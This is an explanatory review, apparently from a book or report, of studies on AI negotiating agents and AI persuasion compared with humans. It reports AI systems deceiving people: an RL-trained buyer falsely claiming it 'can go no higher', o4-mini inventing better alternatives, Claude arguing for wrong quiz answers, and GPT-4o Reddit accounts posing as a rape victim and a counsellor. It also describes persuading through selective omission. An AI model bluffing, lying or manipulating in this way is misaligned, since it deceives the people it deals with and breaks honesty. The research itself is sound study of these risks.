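The agents described so far were mostly general-purpose models told to haggle. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead trained a mid-sized Qwen model to be a better buyer. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a high score, as with the van dealer's agent trained on its sales. The buyer practised bargaining over 802 real products with an untrained copy of the same model, which played the seller. The software stopped the seller from accepting a price below its cost.

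For a completed purchase, the score was:

reward = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

*B* is the buyer's budget, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the price. In the bicycle example, buying at $38 would score 37/45, or 0.82, and buying at $65 would score 0.22. Ending without a deal scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, any purchase gave a negative score, so the buyer scored highest by walking away. The score did not depend on what the seller gained or on whether the buyer told the truth.

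Before training, the model tended to open with an offer close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open lower, which led to lower prices, but it cut its offers so far that sellers refused to deal. Between rounds 20 and 30 it raised its opening offers a little, and agreements recovered. After that it lowered them again, but it kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90 per cent of possible deals.

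Liu and colleagues compare the untrained and trained versions of the model as buyers of a beauty product. The list price was $70 and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model offered $50. When the seller asked for $60, it immediately went up to its $56 limit, which left it with no gain. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25, then to $30, and wrote, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted $30.

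That sentence was false, since the buyer could have gone $26 higher. Liu and colleagues describe the tactic as persuasion, but a false statement about one's limit doesn't give the seller a reason to examine. The deception is mild, because hagglers often bluff this way and an experienced seller would discount it. It still illustrates the argument that an agent with a stake will manipulate, because the training rewarded a low price and didn't penalize lying to get one. One transcript cannot show how often the agent bluffed.

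On 128 products it had not seen before, the trained buyer took 84 per cent of the surplus in the deals it completed. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 took 44 per cent and the untrained model 24 per cent. The seller never sold at a loss, so even a deal that gave it only a sixth of the surplus was better for it than no deal.

Against GPT-5.4, a tougher seller, the trained buyer averaged a score of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. But it reached agreement in only 75 per cent of the negotiations where a deal was possible, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4. Training can favour this because better prices can outweigh the lost deals. In an invented case, a mild agent buys the bicycle at $65 in 95 attempts out of 100, while a hard one pays $38 but succeeds in only 60.

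| Average gain per attempt | Mild agent | Hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $9.50 | $22.20 |
| Seller | $33.25 | $4.80 |
| Both together | $42.75 | $27.00 |

Training on the buyer's gain will pick the hard agent, even though more than a third of the total surplus disappears in failed deals.

Training agents for gain can also teach them to negotiate more constructively. The small models in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) learned to concede more selectively. In a game where two sides divided supplies such as food, the trained agent held firm on what it needed most and gave way on what it needed least. It conceded too much in 13.6 per cent of games, down from 17.3 per cent before training. When the other side has different priorities, such trades increase the surplus as well as the agent's share.

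How an agent bargains depends a lot on how its deals are scored in training. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the score for the agent's gain was zero whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a deal worse than its limit. As a result, a model that had already learned to refuse bad deals became less selective after reinforcement learning.

### People, language models and a calculating bargainer

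*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, language models and a program written to play well in the same trading game. Each game had three players, who each began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps, and the people kept their gains as a bonus.

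The program, which the researchers call a Bayesian agent, keeps a list of what the other players' chips might be worth to them. For each possible swap, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that somebody will accept, then proposes the swap with the highest result.

| Green chips offered for five blue | Its gain if accepted | Chance that at least one player accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
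| 3 | $2.50 | 40% | $0.99 |
| 4 | $2.00 | 56% | $1.11 |
| 5 | $1.50 | 69% | $1.04 |

The agent offers four, although an even swap would succeed more often. If both players refuse, it infers that each values blue chips at 40 cents or more and adjusts its next proposal.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain, even though players often rejected their offers. In the three-colour version, people and OpenAI's GPT-4o did about equally well, at 59 and 62 per cent, but made different kinds of offers. People mostly proposed trading about one chip for one, which looks fair even when the chips are worth different amounts. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other language models usually accepted.

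Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment does not show which kind would gain if they played each other. A model that gives chips away does fine among other generous models, but it would probably lose to a Bayesian agent. Qian and colleagues suspect that the models' generosity comes from training on cooperative conversations, though they did not test this. The models were from 2024. The Bayesian agent was written for this particular game, so it might do badly where reputation matters.

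Later models also vary in how generous they are. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with people in two games about dividing money. In the dictator game, the recipient has to take what the proposer gives. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse, leaving both with nothing, so a calculating proposer offers more. Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, and four were consistently more generous than people.

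Some models also bluff. In the *LLM Rationalis?* experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini made up a better alternative to the deal 7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people. A seller's false claim that another buyer is waiting changes the listener's idea of the bargaining range and can make a bad split look good.

### People across the table from a machine

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) report in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate terms with suppliers, and that the clothing retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with customers. In their own laboratory experiment in Osaka, 78 people divided 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4.

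The first player proposed how to split 100 points. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of the first player's points to 60 per cent of what it had been, and the second player's to 40 per cent. The first player could therefore offer very little. In the final stage, they could claim all 100 points, worth 36 after two cuts. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer them 60 points in the middle stage, worth 36 after one cut, and keep 40, worth 16. So a first offer of 16 points should be enough for an opponent who cares only about points.

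GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. In a third version of the experiment, the AI's points could become another participant's earnings.

| | Facing a person | Facing GPT-5.4 | Facing GPT-5.4, when a person may get its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
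| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Average earnings of a person moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average earnings of a person moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

The people who moved first gained most from facing a machine, about five points a round, because they offered it less and it usually accepted. When GPT-5.4 refused, its counteroffer gave the person more than half the points on average, and nearly always left it worse off than if it had accepted the first offer. People who moved second earned slightly less than they did against other people. Each version had 26 people, mostly students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The game consisted of offers and refusals, so it shows how people treated an AI opponent, not how well the AI could argue.

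*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that separated the effect of being labelled as AI from the effect of the machine's own behaviour. In groups of three, 2,234 people bargained over how to divide 12 points, and any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen told players that some of their opponents were AI. The players labelled as AI did not know about the label.

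In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less a round than those labelled as human. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. About 29 per cent of the earnings gap arose because AI-labelled players were left out of deals more often, and the rest because they got less when included. The gap appeared even when all three players had agreed to the split. Players in these groups kept the same partners for ten rounds, and the gap showed no clear sign of shrinking.

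It made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person. The gap was £0.160 a round under one description and £0.148 under the other, although the data could not exclude a modest effect. Similarly, opening offers in the Osaka study did not rise when a person might receive the AI's points. The human beneficiary mattered there only when people decided whether to refuse an offer, which could cost the beneficiary money. A florist who sends an agent to buy her next van may therefore get worse opening offers than if she went herself.

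Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally made no distinction between human and algorithmic opponents, although they gave up more money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. Vaccaro and Curhan call the evidence on whether people treat machines differently mixed, and the studies use such different games that a single answer is unlikely.

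In some settings the machine gets the better deal. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with language models playing their suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers, the models obtained higher prices and a larger share of the gain. In another study they cite, by Shen and Jin, people moved their counteroffers less when facing an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. If a customer treats a seller's opening price as an expert valuation, the seller gains from that trust without making any argument.

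Most of these effects depend on people believing that they face a machine. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made decisions for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether one was involved. A company that expects people to make its agent worse offers has a financial reason to leave customers unsure whether they are dealing with an AI.

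## Are machines more persuasive than people?

An agent can negotiate a good price through patience, or a good guess at the other side's limit, without changing anyone's mind. To measure persuasion separately, researchers give people and machines the same position to argue and compare how far each moves an audience. Until 2024, these comparisons usually found the two about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. They found AI communicators, from virtual assistants to robot journalists, as persuasive as people overall, though weaker at changing what people intended to do. In April 2024 Anthropic published a test in which people and several versions of Claude wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on emerging issues such as online content moderation. The people's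 arguments moved readers most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was not statistically significant, and each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. The human writers had no special training in persuasion, and readers saw a single message and could not reply.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations between models and people, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages from GPT-4 or older models. In most of the newer experiments, both models and people persuade through live conversation, and the models have been more persuasive.

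### A quiz with lies in it

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions that have a right answer. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, choosing between two answers to each question and earning money for correct ones. During the quiz, 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not help them.

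| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the truth | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for the truth or against it. It raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued against, while the human persuaders moved it by about 8 points in each direction. People working alone already got 70 per cent right, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. This may explain why Claude's lies seem to have worked better than its honest advice.

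Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often. The gap then closed by roughly a point per question, to about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the start. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. Its influence also fell after a quiz taker had resisted it by staying at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, people followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. Human persuaders lost almost no influence after being resisted in the same way.

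This is some of the better evidence for the view, held by defenders of honest bargaining, that an agent that lies loses influence when it keeps dealing with the same person. However, the researchers did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, and deception was hard to keep up in the quiz because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often to people who knew the right one. An agent that misled a customer once in fifty messages, about something she could not check, would probably keep her trust for much longer.

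In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 persuaded quiz takers of correct answers about as often as human persuaders did. It persuaded them of wrong answers more often than the humans did, 34.7 per cent of the time compared with 28.2 per cent. The human figures came from the first experiment, so the two groups of quiz takers may have differed in ways other than who was persuading them.

The human persuaders in this study were online participants hoping for a bonus. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so Claude may have been more persuasive mostly because they made little effort.

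### Debaters, canvassers and a tournament

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for better human persuaders. They recruited members of the public online as recipients and paid them about £12 an hour. The experiment covered ten British policy positions and had the usual design, with ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation and a control group that chatted about something non-political. Software matched each recipient on arrival with a person or an AI, and the two exchanged text messages for up to ten turns, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell recipients whether their partner was human.

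Across the three studies of attitudes, six models from four companies served as persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told all six to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. There were four groups of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
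| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the AI's own persuasive effect, about 13 points. A lead as large as any of these four would very rarely occur by chance.

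The researchers chose the selected laypeople through a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over four elimination rounds. They invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue. Both groups could win prizes of up to £1,000, and both earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effect relative to the AI's. A persuader half as effective as the AI therefore earned about £7.50 per conversation, close to the selected laypeople's average.

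The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did worse than the debaters. They had no paid preparation and no practice on the platform, and they were arguing positions that the debaters had chosen. They also had to type, whereas canvassers usually talk. The result is fair evidence of how well canvassers persuade in a chat window, but much weaker evidence about doorstep canvassing. In a fourth study, canvassers from the same firm raised less money for charity than an AI did.

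Because an average can hide exceptional individuals, the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies, counting debaters who took part in both studies twice. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's 13.9 points in those studies, and the highest was 9.9. These estimates are deliberately cautious. Many persuaders held only ten or twenty conversations, too few to judge anyone reliably, so the method moves each person's score towards their group's average. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI. About 16 would have done so by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

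The AI led on all ten positions, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among recipients who had started out disagreeing. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes and 3.7 for someone three-quarters of the way up. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a person who already rates a position at 80 can rise by only 20. Even so, the pattern suggests that the AI did not win mainly by strengthening views people already held.

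### Coaching the people and slowing the machine

Top board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried the same approach with the debaters. For the second study, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the recipient. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

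After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19 per cent longer and made about 50 per cent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points for debaters before coaching. Both figures compare the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own study, which is why the 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table.

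The researchers then handicapped the machine. In the first study a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. One version of the AI now had to answer after about 92 seconds and keep its messages to around 51 words. Delaying a reply is easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the team reset the target each day:

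next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the average length the researchers wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose a model aiming for 51 words has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The final average across all the models was 55 words, slightly below the coached debaters' 59.

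Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points, about as much as it beat the debaters.

The machine's advantage over the best human group seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, and the restricted AI made far fewer checkable claims. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The models may also have been able to write better short messages, since nobody had trained them to persuade briefly. Even so, the debaters were a high standard to match, because they had by then done about 16 hours of paid preparation and seven of practice. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI that only matched them.

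Recipients rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted version, but the unrestricted version was more persuasive. This also gives some reason to doubt that the AI won because recipients took it for a well-informed human.

### Against a campaign advertisement

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with political advertisements, because campaigns buy advertisements and rarely use expert debaters to persuade voters. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, in August 2025, a chatbot argued either that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Other people watched a 30 to 60 second video in which a human advocate made the case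 on tuition, or a video unrelated to politics.

The results are in different units from those in the debaters' study. They show how many more people per hundred took the side being argued, compared with the group that saw no persuasion.

| | Tuition for immigrants | Against the $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
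| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

All four chatbots were more persuasive than the video on both issues. Chen and colleagues had earlier found no difference between older chatbots and advertisements, so newer models appear to have become more persuasive.

Only the tuition column is a clean comparison, though, because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page. The team instead used a figure from its previous experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Without the adjustment, that figure was 9.7, still below every chatbot's.

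The chatbot also took much more of the audience's attention than the video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and the person had to write back. For a campaign that can get voters to sit through either one, the chatbot is the better choice. But an advertisement can reach people who would never start a conversation about the minimum wage, and the experiment didn't measure how many people would start one. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of people who see an online message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, so reach can matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

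The second experiment, in November 2025, had no video, used newer models and had them argue against each person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error are wide because results varied a lot between issues, but Claude came top and Grok at or near the bottom in both experiments. The seven-point gap between them is as large as the gap between the average chatbot and the video on tuition, so a campaign's choice of model could matter as much as choosing a chatbot over a video.

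The best instructions differed between models. Some chatbots were simply asked to persuade, while others were also told to rely on information, using wording from earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues. The added instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect slightly, from 17.4 to 20.3, but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. Every AI persuader in the debaters' study had a similar instruction, so OpenAI's models may have been less persuasive there than they could have been.

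Both topics were divisive American issues, and all the models did much better arguing the liberal side than the conservative one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26% of people when it argued for a policy and 12% when it argued against. The models may be better at liberal arguments, or people who started out opposed may have been easier to move. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each person heard the side they disagreed with.

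### What the contests leave out

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, accepts that AI beats expert humans in these experiments but places its overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch and Hackenburg and colleagues disagree partly over what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, shaping tastes and holding a mass audience, while Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI wins in text conversations. Linch also argues that if AI persuaded as well as professionals do, its effects on the world would be easier to see. This is a reasonable expectation, but a very skilled agent can have little visible effect if few people talk to it for long.

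The biggest doubt about whether these results hold outside the laboratory is how long people will talk to the machine. The recipients were paid volunteers, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The machine's advantage depends on people reading its 300-word replies. Someone who opens a dealer's chat window to ask a price may skim the first paragraph and leave, which would remove that advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that 14 minutes of sustained typing would be hard to reproduce without paying people.

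The researchers have stronger evidence against the objection that their volunteers were unusual. The AI's lead held in people's first session, before they could have become practised at the task, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. In the first two studies, more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with AI, but the AI still led under pessimistic assumptions about those who had left. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence doesn't cover people who would never sign up to argue with a stranger online.

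The contests also took place entirely in text. The researchers doubt that speech would help the humans much, citing one study in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text and another in which skilled, non-judgmental listening on a video call added nothing. Their own speed experiment suggests that the medium matters more than this. Reading 294 words takes a little over a minute, but speaking them takes about two, and a listener who wants to interrupt will do so well before the end. If the machine's advantage comes from producing more words, a phone call should remove a good part of it, though these experiments did not test that.

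The chat software also limited the human persuaders. It disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. People who sell by chat for a living have stock answers ready to paste. The coached debaters had studied the AI's suggestions beforehand but could not consult it during a conversation, so the study did not test how well a good persuader does with live AI help.

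Linch gives a lot of weight to a comparison among people who did not know they were in a study. Researchers in Zurich ran accounts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users. In OpenAI's own laboratory test, where contractors rated written arguments, the same model had reached only about the 78th percentile. But one of the Reddit accounts posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so the result reflects false credentials as well as argument. The study was unethical, as Linch says, but the deception also made it more realistic, because a fraudster would invent credentials too. However, the forum's users had asked others to change their minds, which most people have not.

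All the human persuaders in the debaters' study were strangers to their recipients. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage may not extend to people the recipient already trusts, such as a doctor texting a patient or a friend urging someone to vote. They also list experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians among the groups that might do better than the ones they tested.

Salespeople are easy to compare with machines because many of them already work in chat windows. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a field experiment on 20 websites selling furniture, hotel rooms, holiday rentals and beauty products. It compares an AI sales agent called Javo with 59 live-chat staff working their usual shifts with their usual tools and incentives. Javo tells customers that it is an AI, while the staff appear under their first names, so the results reflect how customers react to the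 AI label as well as how well each side sells.

The experiment counts the agent, Javo, as good enough if the data rule out a conversion rate more than a tenth lower than the staff's. If staff sell to 5 per cent of the people who chat with them, Javo passes as long as its true rate is very unlikely to be below 4.5 per cent. The experiment allows this shortfall because a shop can afford to lose a few sales if a conversation with the agent costs a small fraction of one with a person.

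## What makes machine arguments work, and whether truth helps

When researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it lost its lead over the debaters, which suggests that it had been winning by supplying more information. Another common explanation is tailoring, in which the agent learns enough about a person to pick the argument most likely to work on them. A third is psychological technique, such as telling a story or pointing out that similar people already agree. A van dealer's agent could send the florist pages of running costs, work out that she dreads another breakdown, or tell her about a baker whose new van saved his business. A good seller would do all three, so researchers have to separate them deliberately.

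### Facts against stories

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues, and collected nearly 77,000 responses from adults in Britain. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to fit the position to the listener's moral values, to draw out the listener's own views before arguing (known as deep canvassing), or to give plenty of facts and evidence.

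Instructing the model to give facts worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction, an increase of 27 per cent. The next best instruction added only 1.4 points to the basic one. Instructions to use deep canvassing, which has worked for human canvassers on doorsteps, or to appeal to moral values both did worse than the basic instruction.

To see whether information explained these differences, the researchers used GPT-4o to count claims that could be fact-checked. It found 466,769, and its counts on a sample agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but it is very uncertain (the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions to compare. Across all combinations of model, training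 and instruction, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects.

In the debaters' contest, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was just as close among the human groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, it made little difference whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The AI was 0.9 points ahead or 1.4 behind, depending on whether they included the slowed version, and neither difference was statistically significant.

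These are correlations across conditions. Nobody assigned persuaders to make a set number of claims, and groups that made more may have differed in other ways. The slowed AI comes closest to a controlled test, but it had to write less and reply later as well as make fewer claims. Still, recipients rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and reported learning about 12 points less, while their ratings of its warmth fell about half as much. This is what one would expect if the missing information mattered most.

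Each extra claim also seems to add less than the one before. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the slowed version, which at 0.3 points each should have given it a lead of about 7.5 points, but it led by only 4.2. The researchers do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it.

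In 71 per cent of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. Relying on facts does not always help, however, as Chen and colleagues found that a similar instruction to do so nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

### Personal details add little to a political argument

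Hackenburg and colleagues also tested tailoring in the Levers study. They gave some models the person's starting attitude and reasons for it. In the later experiments, they also used details such as age, gender and party to train models and select replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than one point.

Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes American experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues with similar results. Nearly 3,700 people saw arguments against their own views on immigration or schools. Some read a generic paragraph, and some read one written for their demographic profile. Others debated with the AI for six turns or had a conversation in which it asked reflective questions. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other approaches persuaded people more than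 the generic paragraph.

That conflicts on one point with the Levers study, where conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. A likely explanation is that Argyle's team kept the content constant, checking that the messages in every group made the same core arguments and differed only in presentation. If conversation helps mainly by making room for more information, it should add little once everyone gets the same information, as Argyle's team found. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

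Personal details may have done so little here because the evidence for a policy is much the same whoever is listening, and almost any fact in its favour helps. In a sale, by contrast, a fact that persuades one customer may drive away another.

### Finding out what the other person wants

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the persuader has to choose facts to suit the recipient. They wanted to know whether a persuader could plan using theory of mind, the ability to understand people's behaviour through what they believe and want. The persuader would have to find out what somebody knows and values, then decide what to tell them.

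The game has three proposals, each with three features. The persuader knows all nine facts and wants the recipient to choose one particular proposal. The recipient lacks four of the facts, and revealing all of them leads the recipient to choose a different proposal. In an invented example, a florist is choosing between three vans and wants low fuel use, plenty of space and a long warranty. She scores one point for each good feature and minus one for each bad one. She does not know the facts marked with an asterisk, and scores them as zero. The agent wants to sell her van A.

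| Van | Fuel use | Space | Warranty | Her score at first | After two facts | After all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good* | good | average | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | good* | good* | good | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | good | good | poor* | 2 | 1 | 1 |

She starts out preferring C. If the agent tells her that A is cheap to run and that C has a poor warranty, she switches to A. If it also tells her about B's fuel use and space, she buys B.

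An agent that reveals facts at random will seldom get this right. For *n* facts drawn at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of success is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of drawing neither of the two harmful facts among the nine. The part in brackets is the chance of then drawing both useful facts from the other seven. Six draws give the best chance of doing both, 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5 per cent.

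OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, and people recruited online each played this game as persuaders against three kinds of recipient. The first was a program that chose strictly by its assigned values and the facts it had, and that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The second was people playing a role with assigned values, and the third was people acting on their own values. The persuader could see what the recipient knew and wanted in half the conditions and had to find out in the other half.

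| Recipient | Knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 a game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). With human recipients who held their own views, it asked even fewer questions, about 0.6 a game, but still did at least as well as the human persuaders.

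Moore and colleagues think people were easier for o3 to persuade because they volunteered what they cared about and were open to changing it. In one conversation, o3 seemed to argue that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument that changes how much somebody values safety rather than what they know. In some of the successful games, the persuader's proposal also suited the recipient better than their first choice did, and human recipients were more willing than the program to take an option that helped both sides.

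The results in the bottom rows of the table are tentative. The 94 per cent is 17 games out of 18, and the researchers discarded more than half of the trials with real values, mostly because the recipient's first choice did not match their survey answers. When they relaxed that rule, o3 still beat people when it could see the recipient's values, but the gap between its two results was no longer significant.

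*Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview, describes a similar difference between GPT-4 and human persuaders. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences to the humans' two, while the humans were better at asking questions. GPT-4's practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy, was one of the main reasons it persuaded people.

For appeals to self-interest, Moore and colleagues' results matter more than the 0.43 points from political personalisation, because such appeals only persuade if the agent knows what the recipient counts as a gain. o3 was poor at finding that out but very good at using the information once it was provided. A dealer's agent that already has the florist's earlier messages and purchases is in nearly the same position as o3 when it could see everything. Newer models may also be better at asking for this information.

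The same knowledge makes it easier to mislead her. In the van example, the agent succeeds by telling her two truths and saying nothing about van B. She gains, since A suits her better than C, but the agent would not have persuaded her if she had known everything it knew.

### People argue back less

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) looks at what the recipient does, whereas the explanations so far have concerned what the agent writes. Tomaino and a colleague had people debate everyday questions, such as the best time of day for exercise. They told some people that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a fellow participant. In both cases a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's starting view.

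People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought it had either no real opinions or fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, and that arguing back less left them more open to its position.

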